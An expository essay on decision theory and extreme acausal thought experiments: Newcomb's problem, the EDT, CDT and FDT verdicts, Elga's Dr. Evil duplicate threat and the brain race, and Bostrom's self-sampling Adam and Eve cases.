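# Extreme acausal scenarios as reductio tests of decision theories and of predictions about superintelligence

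## Decision theories, acausal scenarios and the form of a reductio

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and values. Its main schools agree in ordinary cases but disagree when a choice bears on an outcome without causing it, for instance because someone has already predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. Philosophers have invented many such cases, including a threat to torture an exact duplicate of the agent, a bomb planted by a predictor, and a vengeful machine that does not yet exist. They usually use these cases to argue that a theory is false because it recommends something absurd. Researchers who think about artificial intelligence have taken up the same cases because a computer program may have to deal with copies and simulations of itself.

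### Newcomb's problem

Most of these cases descend from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record, whom later writers often call Omega, has already forecast her choice, put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing, and left. The agent knows all of this.

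| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either column. This is the argument from dominance, and it does not depend on the predictor's record.

The opposing argument uses only the predictor's record. Suppose the forecast is right with probability p, whichever choice she makes. Given that she takes one box, she can expect 1,000,000p dollars. Given that she takes both, she can expect 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing has the higher expectation when p is above 0.5005, so the two arguments conflict even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, the expectations are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general threshold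 as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

Nozick found that people divided almost evenly over the puzzle, and that many on each side thought the other side silly. The split persisted in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one, according to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### Three theories

The three theories that matter here all recommend maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

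EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) · U(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is how much the agent values o. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) treats the probability term as a placeholder that different theories fill in differently. The theories disagree about what "if" means in "the probability of o if the agent does a".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability, where x stands for everything the agent has observed:

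EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

For each act a, the agent imagines learning that she has done it and revises all her beliefs accordingly. She then picks the act that would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem she picks one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $990,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing. She must not already be certain what she will do, because she cannot conditionalise on an act to which she gives probability zero.

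Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o)

The operator do(a) sets the act to a, recomputes everything downstream of the act, and leaves everything else unchanged, including the contents of the opaque box. Let f be the agent's probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000f and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000f + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever f is, so she takes both boxes. Older formulations do not use Pearl's machinery. Robert Stalnaker used the probabilities of conditionals of the form "if she were to do a, x would happen", and Lewis later averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* finds that these formulations all give the same recommendation in cases like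 Newcomb's.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, wrote it up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, one that takes in beliefs and observations and returns an act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) · U(o)

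P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is her map of what depends on what, including what depends on the results of computations. She supposes that the function she is computing gives a different output and that everything else that computes or models this function changes to match, not just that her hand moves differently. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled this function, so the opaque box is probably full if the output is to take one box and probably empty if the output is to take both. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box.

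Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a problem with the formula. If the function returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, such as that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. They have no general method for working out what would follow, and take the map G as given. Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this leaves the theory seriously underspecified. FDT belongs to a wider family, logical decision theory (LDT), and nobody has yet written down a finished version of LDT.

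### Transparent boxes and updatelessness

EDT and FDT agree about the original puzzle but disagree about a version in which both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor has put in the million if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent looks and sees that the million is there.

CDT recommends taking everything, since that yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. EDT recommends the same, because once the agent has conditionalised on seeing the million, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there. A good predictor can foresee this, so followers of either theory nearly always see an empty box.

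FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, even with the million in plain view. It helps to list the possible policies, meaning rules that settle in advance what to do on each thing one might see. With opaque boxes there were two. With transparent boxes there are four, as *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. At 99% accuracy they are worth the following:

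| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

An updateless theory chooses the line of this table that looked best before the agent saw anything, and sticks to it afterwards. That is the top line, so an agent who sees the million takes one box. An FDT agent also takes one box, but for a slightly different reason. She uses the observation only to identify which output she is considering, namely what her procedure returns on the input "full", and not to rule out possibilities. If q is her probability of taking both boxes on seeing an empty one, returning "one box" is worth $990,000 + $10q and returning "both" is worth $10,010 + $990q.

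The idea comes from Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Wei Dai asked how a program should choose its output on a given input. The proposal was that it should consider every place where it, or something logically equivalent to it, runs on that input, without first discarding the worlds that the input seems to exclude. A later version selects a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a calculation that does not depend on any input. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, compute

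EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible course of events and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent implements f. Find the best mapping, f\*, and on receiving input X return f\*(X).

Wei Dai's example of counterfactual mugging shows the appeal of updatelessness. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. A policy of paying is worth about $4,950 before the toss, but minus $100 once the coin has landed heads. Followers of CDT and EDT would therefore commit to paying before the toss and refuse after heads. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives this inconsistency over time as a motive for the theory. However, an updateless theory needs someone to specify the state of ignorance from which to judge policies. Demski's *Coherent Care*,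 which broadly favours updatelessness, counts this as a real drawback, since it is unclear what an agent's starting beliefs are in real life, or which mathematical truths they should already include.

### What makes a scenario acausal

The predictor's early departure makes Newcomb's problem vivid but is not essential to it. Lewis observed that the forecast could come during the choice or after it, so long as the choice has no effect on it. The problem doesn't even need a forecast. Suppose two people who reason alike are in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma between twins, and it has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast.

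A scenario is acausal when a choice correlates with an outcome, or has a logical connection to it, without causing it. Leslie (1991) coined "quasi-causing" for what an agent does in such a scenario. If an agent with a perfect double in the other half of the universe throws a stone, the double throws one too. Nothing passes between them, yet the agent has made sure that the double throws. Leslie held that this is as good as causation for getting things done, but causal decision theorists disagree. The connection can have three quite different sources, and arguments go wrong when they switch between them.

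Sometimes the connection is only a correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. The numbers match those in Newcomb's problem, so EDT, on the usual reading, recommends not smoking. CDT recommends smoking. FDT does too, because a lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the case to two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink.

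Two agents are more closely linked when they share a decision procedure. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, though neither affects the other, and if the sum were different, both would show that different result. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between twins who run the same reasoning, and between an agent and a predictor who has an accurate model of her. An agent following FDT takes this dependence into account when choosing, while one following CDT ignores it unless there is also a causal link.

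The remaining source is uncertainty about which copy one is. Lewis thought the best way to predict an agent's choice was to put a replica of her in a replica of her predicament and watch what it does. If the replica is good enough, an agent looking at the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the replica. Philosophers call beliefs about who and where one is self-locating, and uncertainty of this kind can change what CDT recommends. Let s be her probability of being the replica, and suppose that she cares only about the money the original takes home. If she is the replica, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the original, one-boxing forgoes $1,000. So CDT recommends one-boxing whenever 1,000,000s exceeds 1,000(1 − s), or when s is above 1/1001, about 0.1 per cent. The argument relies only on ordinary causation and her uncertainty about which copy she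 is. It fails if the replica cares only about itself, since the replica never receives the money.

All three connections are present when the predictor works by simulating the agent. If the agent knows she is the original, or if the predictor relies on crude statistics, at least one of them disappears, and a theory's recommendation may change.

### The argument and the replies

A reductio rejects a claim by deriving something unacceptable from it. In mathematics the unacceptable thing is a contradiction. Decision theorists seldom get one. What they get is a recommendation that strikes them as too absurd to accept, and they reason as follows:

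1. Theory T, with assumptions A, applied to scenario S, yields verdict V.
2. V is absurd.
3. So T is false.

The assumptions A are whatever the derivation needs beyond the theory itself: what the agent believes and wants, what she knows about her own mind, and which acts are open to her. In the smoking lesion case, T is EDT, and A includes that the agent has no idea whether she has the lesion and takes the general statistics to apply to her. V is that she should give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a disease that she either already has or does not have. Many philosophers found V absurd and rejected EDT.

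The argument is not valid as it stands. Steps 1 and 2 show that something is wrong, but not that T is false. That conclusion also requires the premises that S is a possible situation, that the assumptions are acceptable, and that a true theory of rational choice never gives absurd advice. A defender of T therefore has four replies.

1. T does not yield V.
2. S is incoherent or underdescribed.
3. An assumption in A is at fault, and not T.
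4. V is acceptable after all.

Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" of EDT denies that T yields V. If the lesion works by producing a taste for smoking, an agent who notices this taste (the tickle) already has the evidence about her lesion that smoking would have given her. Given the tickle, cancer is equally likely whether she smokes or abstains, so EDT lets her smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the same reasoning would make EDT recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since the agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction. The defence assumes that the agent knows her own beliefs and desires. Lewis and others objected that some agents do not, and the defence may also fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does.

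Yudkowsky and Soares reject the smoking lesion problem itself as "badly confused", although FDT handles it well. In a population of evidential decision theorists, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation for the agent to worry about. Demski finds that the scenario has a similar defect under CDT. An agent who knows that she follows CDT, in a population that also follows it, expects everyone to smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so she cannot believe the statistics either.

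Other scenarios can be repaired. Suppose the predictor in the transparent-box case had to forecast how many boxes the agent will actually take. An agent who would take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there would make every forecast wrong. Meacham, discussing an early version of the case, excludes such agents by stipulation. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full.

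Satan's Apple, a case due to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, illustrates the reply that an assumption is at fault. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve at ever shorter intervals. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Accepting any single piece can't turn a finite number of acceptances into an infinite one, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking each piece as it comes, and Eve ends up 9 units worse off than if she had eaten nothing. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself in advance to stop, not the theories.

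Meacham turns their reply into the general principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He shows that EDT's bad result in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem would then not count against it, since an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself before looking would do so and get rich. CDT's bad result in the original version would still count against it if the prediction was made before the agent was born, because she could not bind herself early enough to affect the prediction. Meacham ultimately rejects the principle.

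Finally, a defender may accept the theory's verdict. Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was. When asked "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?", causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality (whether a test may fairly do that is a separate dispute). Defenders of FDT also accept their theory's verdict when they leave $1,000 in a transparent box, or when they refuse to pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin, arguing that people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz calls that refusal insane, and adds that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an impasse in which critics think the case refutes the theory and defenders insist that the recommendation makes sense.

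Premise 2 is only as strong as the agreement behind it, and people have never agreed much about Newcomb's problem. This is why some invent more extreme cases, hoping that nobody will be willing to accept the verdict.

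## Dr. Evil and the threat to torture his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes one such extreme case. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and is about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both men are now reading this letter. The PDF will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and will torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

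Dr. Evil might reason that he and Dup are in the same state of mind, so he can't tell which of them he is, and that his plans are not worth the risk of torture. In that case he should surrender. Or he might stick to what he thought before the letter came, when he was sure that he was Dr. Evil and that nobody could reach him, and did not care what happened to any duplicates the philosophers made. Dup will be equally sure that he is Dr. Evil, and will be wrong, but on this reasoning Dup's mistake gives Dr. Evil no reason to doubt who he is.

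Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender, and he uses a case from Stalnaker to answer the objection that Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil and ought to trust his memory. O'Leary is locked in the boot of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first waking by then. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't conclude from this that it is 1:00, since he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, once Dr. Evil has read the letter, he can still trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life, but he can't use them to tell whether he is the one who lived it, since the duplicate has the same memories.

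### The indifference principle

This shows at most that Dr. Evil should be unsure. To work out how unsure, Elga uses centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a designated person and time, and it represents the predicament of being that person at that time in that world. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and their designated people are in subjectively indistinguishable states. Elga's principle, Indifference, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", where credence means degree of belief. Dr. Evil should therefore have credence 1/2 that he is Dup.

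The indifference principle applies only to duplicates that share a possible world with the agent. Without that restriction, it would require a reader to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat, in a world quite unlike this one, as to leading an ordinary life. Elga rejects that stronger claim as absurd.

Hartry Field used to tell a story about a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats and notices that they are all receiving sensory stimulation from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". It seems reasonable for him to wonder whether he is one of them. Indifference supports this doubt, and implies that he should be confident he is one if there are enough such brains. In an early blog post, Schwarz thought that this kind of doubt spreads too far, because the principle would leave him very unsure whether he has hands if there were suitable duplicates somewhere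 in the future. Although the maintenance man can see the vats, Indifference applies regardless of distance in space or time, so anyone who accepts his doubt because of Indifference must also accept the doubt about having hands.

### The proof

Elga gives a proof of the principle rather than relying on intuition. In the proof, researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga then adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which the researchers toss during the night. They duplicate Al whatever the result, so adding the coin should not change his opinion about who he is.

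On waking, Al has four possibilities to consider. Write HA for "heads, and I am Al", HD for "heads, and I am the duplicate", and TA and TD for the same with tails. Elga makes three claims about his credences:

1. P(H) = 0.1, because Al knew the chance and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. P(H | HA or TA) = 0.1, because finding out that he is Al would tell him nothing about the coin.
3. P(H | HA or TD) = 0.1.

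By the definition of conditional probability, claims 2 and 3 become

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)] = 0.1

so P(TA) = P(TD). Claim 1 puts the probability of tails at 0.9, so each of these is 0.45. Putting 0.45 for P(TA) in claim 2 gives P(HA) = 0.1 × [P(HA) + 0.45], hence P(HA) = 0.05. That leaves 0.05 for HD.

| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
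| He is the duplicate | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Claim 3 is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with another story. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but if the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma, and if it lands tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes knows at once that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is exactly the information in claim 3. Elga holds that the person who wakes has neither gained nor lost evidence about the toss, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%.

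Someone might reply that the person who wakes up remembers being Al and should therefore conclude that the coin landed heads. But then whoever woke up would announce with relief that he had avoided the coma, and Al could foresee this the night before, even while 90% confident that he would be put in one. Elga considers this plainly wrong. An appendix extends the argument to any pair of similar centred worlds by considering Al's credences supposing he is in one of the two.

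### Disputes over the coma case

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the defence of claim 3 is circular. On their view, the person who wakes has lost information, because he no longer knows who he is, and has gained the information that his identity now goes with the result of the toss. What he should think about the coin therefore depends on how likely he already thought it was that he was Al. Call that prior credence q. Bayes' theorem gives

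P(H | HA or TD) = 0.1q / [0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)]

This equals Elga's figure of 0.1 only when q is 0.5, but the proof was meant to establish that q is 0.5. If q is 0.9, for example, it equals 0.5. If Al uses the corrected value in the rest of the proof, he gets back the q he started with.

Azhar and colleagues still think equal credence is reasonable when nothing favours either identity, and they agree that Dr. Evil ought to surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. They deny only that anyone has proved it. They report that Elga replied by email that claim 3 can be an undefended premise, provided it appeals to people who are not already committed to Indifference. They accept that this removes the circularity, but the premise does not appeal to them.

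If q is 0.9, Al can know in the evening that whoever wakes up will have 50% credence in heads however the coin lands, even though the chance of heads is only 10%. This is odd even if one rejects equal credence for duplicates. But it is not a contradiction, and *Indifference* does not follow from the probability calculus alone. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) also says that the argument depends on assumptions about what is plausible.

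Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, had already criticized the coma case on other grounds. He distinguishes risk, where an agent has good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where she does not. A spin of a fair roulette wheel is risky, while a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain. Indifference principles assign exact probabilities based on ignorance alone, and Weatherson thinks such probabilities are no guide to action. He would represent Al's opinion about whether he is Al by a set of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0.2 to 0.8, and use the same set for whether he is the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without assigning 1/2 to either.

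New evidence can turn a risk, where someone has a definite credence, into an uncertainty, where they have none. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears him celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her credence that it landed 2 was 1/6, but she has no definite credence that horse 2 won, so she no longer has one about the die either. Weatherson argues that the same thing happens to Al's credence in heads when he wakes and finds it tied to his identity. Having no reason to raise or lower that credence does not give Al a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

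Marcoci (2018) argues in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil* that Elga's proof relies on the kind of mistaken reasoning that leads people to stay with their first choice in the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Many people see no reason to switch to the remaining door, though switching doubles their chance of winning.

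Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, makes the most general attack. In the coma case, the two remaining possibilities lie in different possible worlds, one where the coin landed heads and one where it landed tails. A physical process settled which world is actual, so ordinary chances can guide belief. But when Al and his duplicate both wake, both exist in the same world, and no process placed "him" in one body instead of the other. Adlam concludes that only consistency constrains credences between duplicates, and that an answer to the coma case cannot be carried over to them.

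Some arguments try to do without the coma case. Builes, whose argument Adlam discusses, points out that if one duplicate thinks he is more likely to be the original, the other will think the same about himself, and they will disagree despite having the same evidence. Adlam replies that this disagreement is a problem only if there is a single rational answer. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, assume that Dr. Evil's credence in being in a given laboratory should not depend on where the laboratory is. Swapping the battlestation on the moon with its exact replica on Earth would leave the universe unchanged, so they conclude that he should assign the same probability to being in each. They admit that the proof is quick enough to arouse suspicion, and its assumption would not persuade someone who thinks that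 the duplicates' locations matter.

Sebens and Carroll make an exception to Indifference for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a measurement splits the world into branches, each with its own copy of the observer. Counting copies equally would make an observer change her credence in one result from 1/2 to 1/3 merely because someone measured a different particle.

### Infinitely many duplicates

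Weatherson's other objection is that the principle leads to incoherence in cases that start out like Dr. Evil's. Suppose Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and written a serial number on each one's left leg, in ink she cannot see. Morgan must give every number the same credence, which has to be zero, yet she is certain that she has some number. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability that at least one of a list of incompatible possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities, even when the list is infinite.

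Dr. Evil has also made the duplicates immortal. He wipes their memories every fifty years and records the number of wipes on each one's right leg. Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as large as her right one. If she sees 57 on her left leg, only 58 right numbers would make this true and infinitely many would make it false, so she should be certain that it is false. If she instead sees 68 on her right leg, only 68 left numbers would make it false, so she should be certain that it is true. The same goes for any other numbers, so she would be certain of opposite answers depending on which leg she looked at.

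Weatherson's case of Odysseus is a problem for the indifference principle even if the principle is limited to finite numbers of duplicates, as it is in Sebens and Carroll's version. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and will torture Odysseus on a six. On any other result he lets him go, makes two duplicates of him as he was at the start, and rolls once for both of them. If they escape, he makes four, and so on until a six comes up, which will almost certainly happen after finitely many rolls. The total number of people who face a roll is then 1, 3, 7 and so on, of whom 1, 2, 4 and so on are tortured. More than half are tortured in each case, so on each supposition about the total, indifference gives Odysseus a credence above 1/2 that he will be tortured. Yet the chance of a six on his roll is 1/6, which seems to be the credence he should have.

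Weatherson grants that none of this is conclusive. Odysseus goes wrong by assuming that if his credence is above 1/2 on every supposition about the total, it must be above 1/2 overall. Someone who rejects countable additivity need not accept that inference, and some distinguished probability theorists, notably Bruno de Finetti, rejected countable additivity for other reasons. But the inference is attractive, and having to give it up is a real disadvantage of the principle.

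### What it would take to make him surrender

Elga assigns no numbers to Dr. Evil's choice, but they are easy to supply. Let C be what Dr. Evil loses by surrendering and T be how bad the torture would be for Dup, with good treatment in the laboratory counted as zero.

| | He is Dr. Evil | He is Dup |
|---|---|---|
| He surrenders | −C | 0 |
| He refuses | 0 | −T |

Let p be his credence that he is Dup, C the loss from defeat, and T the loss from torture. Surrendering has an expected loss of (1 − p)C and refusing has an expected loss of pT, so he should surrender when p is greater than C/(C + T). At p = 1/2, he should surrender only if torture is worse than defeat. If C is 100 and T is 60, for example, the expected loss is 50 from surrendering and 30 from refusing, so he should launch his bomb.

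Now let the PDF make N duplicates and threaten all of them. By Indifference, his credence that he is a duplicate rises to N/(N + 1), and he should surrender when N × T is greater than C. The figures for C = 100 and T = 60 are as follows:

| Duplicates | Expected cost of surrender | Expected cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 54.5 |

A second duplicate is enough to change his mind. The more duplicates the PDF makes, the milder its threat can be. With a thousand, he should surrender to avoid a punishment only slightly more than a thousandth as bad for him as surrendering.

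If Weatherson is right, Dr. Evil's credences may not settle whether he should surrender. Suppose torture is twice as bad as defeat, so that he should surrender at any credence above 1/3 that he is Dup. If his credences range from 0.4 to 0.6, he should still surrender. If they range from 0.2 to 0.8, he should surrender on only some of them. Rejecting the exact figure of 1/2 still doesn't justify being certain that he is Dr. Evil.

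Adlam argues that when duplicates bet on who they are, their credences represent how much they care about each duplicate's winnings. On this view, someone who cares only about how well the real Dr. Evil does can act as if he were certain to be Dr. Evil without violating any rule of rationality. This defends the reasoning that Elga rejects. But the man reading the letter may be Dup, in which case the PDF will torture him for acting this way, and he will presumably care about his own suffering once the torture begins.

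### The brain race

Dr. Evil could protect himself before the letter comes by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and each subject to torture if it surrenders. On reading the letter, he should think that he is probably one of these brains, and refuse to surrender. The PDF could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil by making millions. Elga credits Stephanie Lewis with the name "brain race" for this escalation, and admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on one.

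With N duplicates who face torture for refusing and M brains who face the same torture for surrendering, Dr. Evil should surrender when

(N − M) × T > C

The lead the PDF needs depends on C and T, not on how many brains Dr. Evil has. If C is 100 and T is 60, the PDF needs two more duplicates than he has brains.

An anonymous referee objected that Dr. Evil knows about the brains only because he remembers installing them. If he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is the man who installed them. Elga answers, as before, that the memory is evidence of what Dr. Evil did, but not evidence that the person remembering it is Dr. Evil. Weatherson noticed a loophole in Elga's wording of Indifference, which compares complete predicaments, down to the last physical detail. Suppose someone tells Dr. Evil about a new element whose half-life could be any of a continuous range of values. Each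 complete predicament then has credence zero, so he satisfies the principle even if he is certain that he is on the moon. Weatherson regards this as a defect in the wording and repairs it so that the principle again rules out that certainty.

The race is not a reductio of Indifference merely because it is a ridiculous way to decide whether the Earth survives. An ordinary arms race is ridiculous too, and nobody concludes that missiles don't matter. Unlike missiles, the duplicates never touch the battlestation. They work only by changing what Dr. Evil should believe about himself, and it's hard to see how to stop that once the first duplicate has given him a reason for doubt. If one copy should worry him, a million copies should worry him more, unless he has some reason to think that he is the original. His memories are not such a reason, since every copy has them.

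The scenario also assumes perfect trust. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF tells the truth, and each side can show that its copies exist and match him exactly. If either side might be bluffing, announcing another million brains may barely change his credences. Much of the absurdity comes from this assumption and from the ease of making copies, so the race is weak evidence against Indifference. The unease has persisted, though. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) uses a different argument to reach the answer that Indifference supports in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, where a sleeper forgets her awakenings, but still calls it unsettling that the principle favours situations with many duplicates. A proposal for deterring a rogue AI with simulated copies relies on the same feature.

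### Why causal decision theory does not help him

The threat has its full force under CDT, even though the case looks acausal because what the PDF does in its laboratory has no effect on the moon. If the agent is Dup, his choice causes the PDF to treat him well or to torture him, and if he is Dr. Evil, surrendering causes his defeat. The sums above count only these effects. Similarly, CDT can recommend one-boxing to an agent who may be the predictor's replica. Elga separates what Dr. Evil should believe from how his beliefs and values should guide his action, and the argument for Indifference concerns only belief. Switching from EDT to CDT would therefore not help someone who finds surrender absurd.

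The choice of decision theory can still matter in close cases, depending on what Dr. Evil wants. So far the calculation has assumed that he minds defeat only if it happens to him. Suppose instead that he wants the Earth destroyed whether or not he is the real Dr. Evil, and also wants to avoid being tortured himself. Let C be 100, let T be 150, and let there be one duplicate. A CDT agent treats the other man's choice as fixed, so surrendering has an expected loss of 50 and refusing one of 75, and he surrenders. An EDT agent takes into account that the two men will almost certainly act alike. If he surrenders, the real Dr. Evil does too and the plan fails, so the expected loss from surrendering rises to 100 and he refuses. An FDT agent gets the same figures as the EDT agent if both men are running the same decision procedure, so he also refuses, even before considering whether a policy of refusing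 threats would have discouraged the PDF from writing.

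## Adam, Eve and the apparent power to change chances

Elga's indifference principle specifies how Dr. Evil should divide his belief among people whose experiences match his own. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) extends the idea to people whose experiences differ from his. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, states it as the rule that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. An observer's reference class is the group she treats herself as a typical member of. In the cases below, it initially contains every intelligent observer who ever lives, but Bostrom later concludes that this class is too broad.

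The rule seems reasonable in a dungeon with a hundred prisoners, each in his own cell, where ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who can't see the outside of his cell should be 90% confident that it is blue, and if all the prisoners bet that way, ninety of them win.

Bostrom's next case goes a step further. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops, and on heads it creates 99 more people in cells 2 to 100. Someone who wakes in a cell should give heads and tails equal credence, according to SSA. She then steps outside and finds that she was in cell 1. This was certain on tails but had a probability of only 1/100 on heads, so by Bayes' theorem

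P(tails | cell 1) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

She still treats herself as a random sample, even though she now knows which cell is hers. The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to birth rank, a person's place in the order of all humans. About 60 billion people came before us. Suppose someone gives 5% credence to there being 200 billion humans in all and 95% to 200 trillion. A rank of 60 billion is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so that person's credence in the smaller total should rise from 5% to 98%.

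Many people want to reject this conclusion, but cosmologists seem to need something like SSA. If the universe is big enough, every possible observation is made by someone, if only by a freak accident. Every theory of such a universe then predicts that someone sees what we see. To test these theories, we have to work out what share of observers would see what we see under each one, and treat that share as the probability that we would see it.

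### Two people or two billion

Bostrom (2002), in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, chapter 9 of his book *Anthropic Bias*, tests the rule on the first two humans. Adam and Eve know that if Eve has a child, they will lose Eden and have billions of descendants. A serpent advises them to embrace and not to worry. Suppose that Eve has an even chance of conceiving, and that the human race will number either two people or two billion. If there are only ever two people, Adam and Eve were certain to be among the first two. If there are two billion, the probability was two in two billion, or one in a billion. So

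P(child | among the first two) = (0.5 × 10⁻⁹) / (0.5 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.5) ≈ 10⁻⁹

Given SSA, the serpent is right that the risk is about one in a billion. Eve may have excellent statistics on how often couples conceive, but they don't change this result, because the prior of one half already accounts for them.

In the second story, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve now have a foolproof way of producing a child, and they firmly intend to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The prior probability of a deer is one in ten thousand. If it comes there will be two people, and if it doesn't there will be N, so Adam's credence in the deer should be

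0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 2/N)

| People who will ever live if no deer comes | Adam's credence that a deer will come |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50% |
| 2 million | 99% |
| 2 billion | 99.999% |

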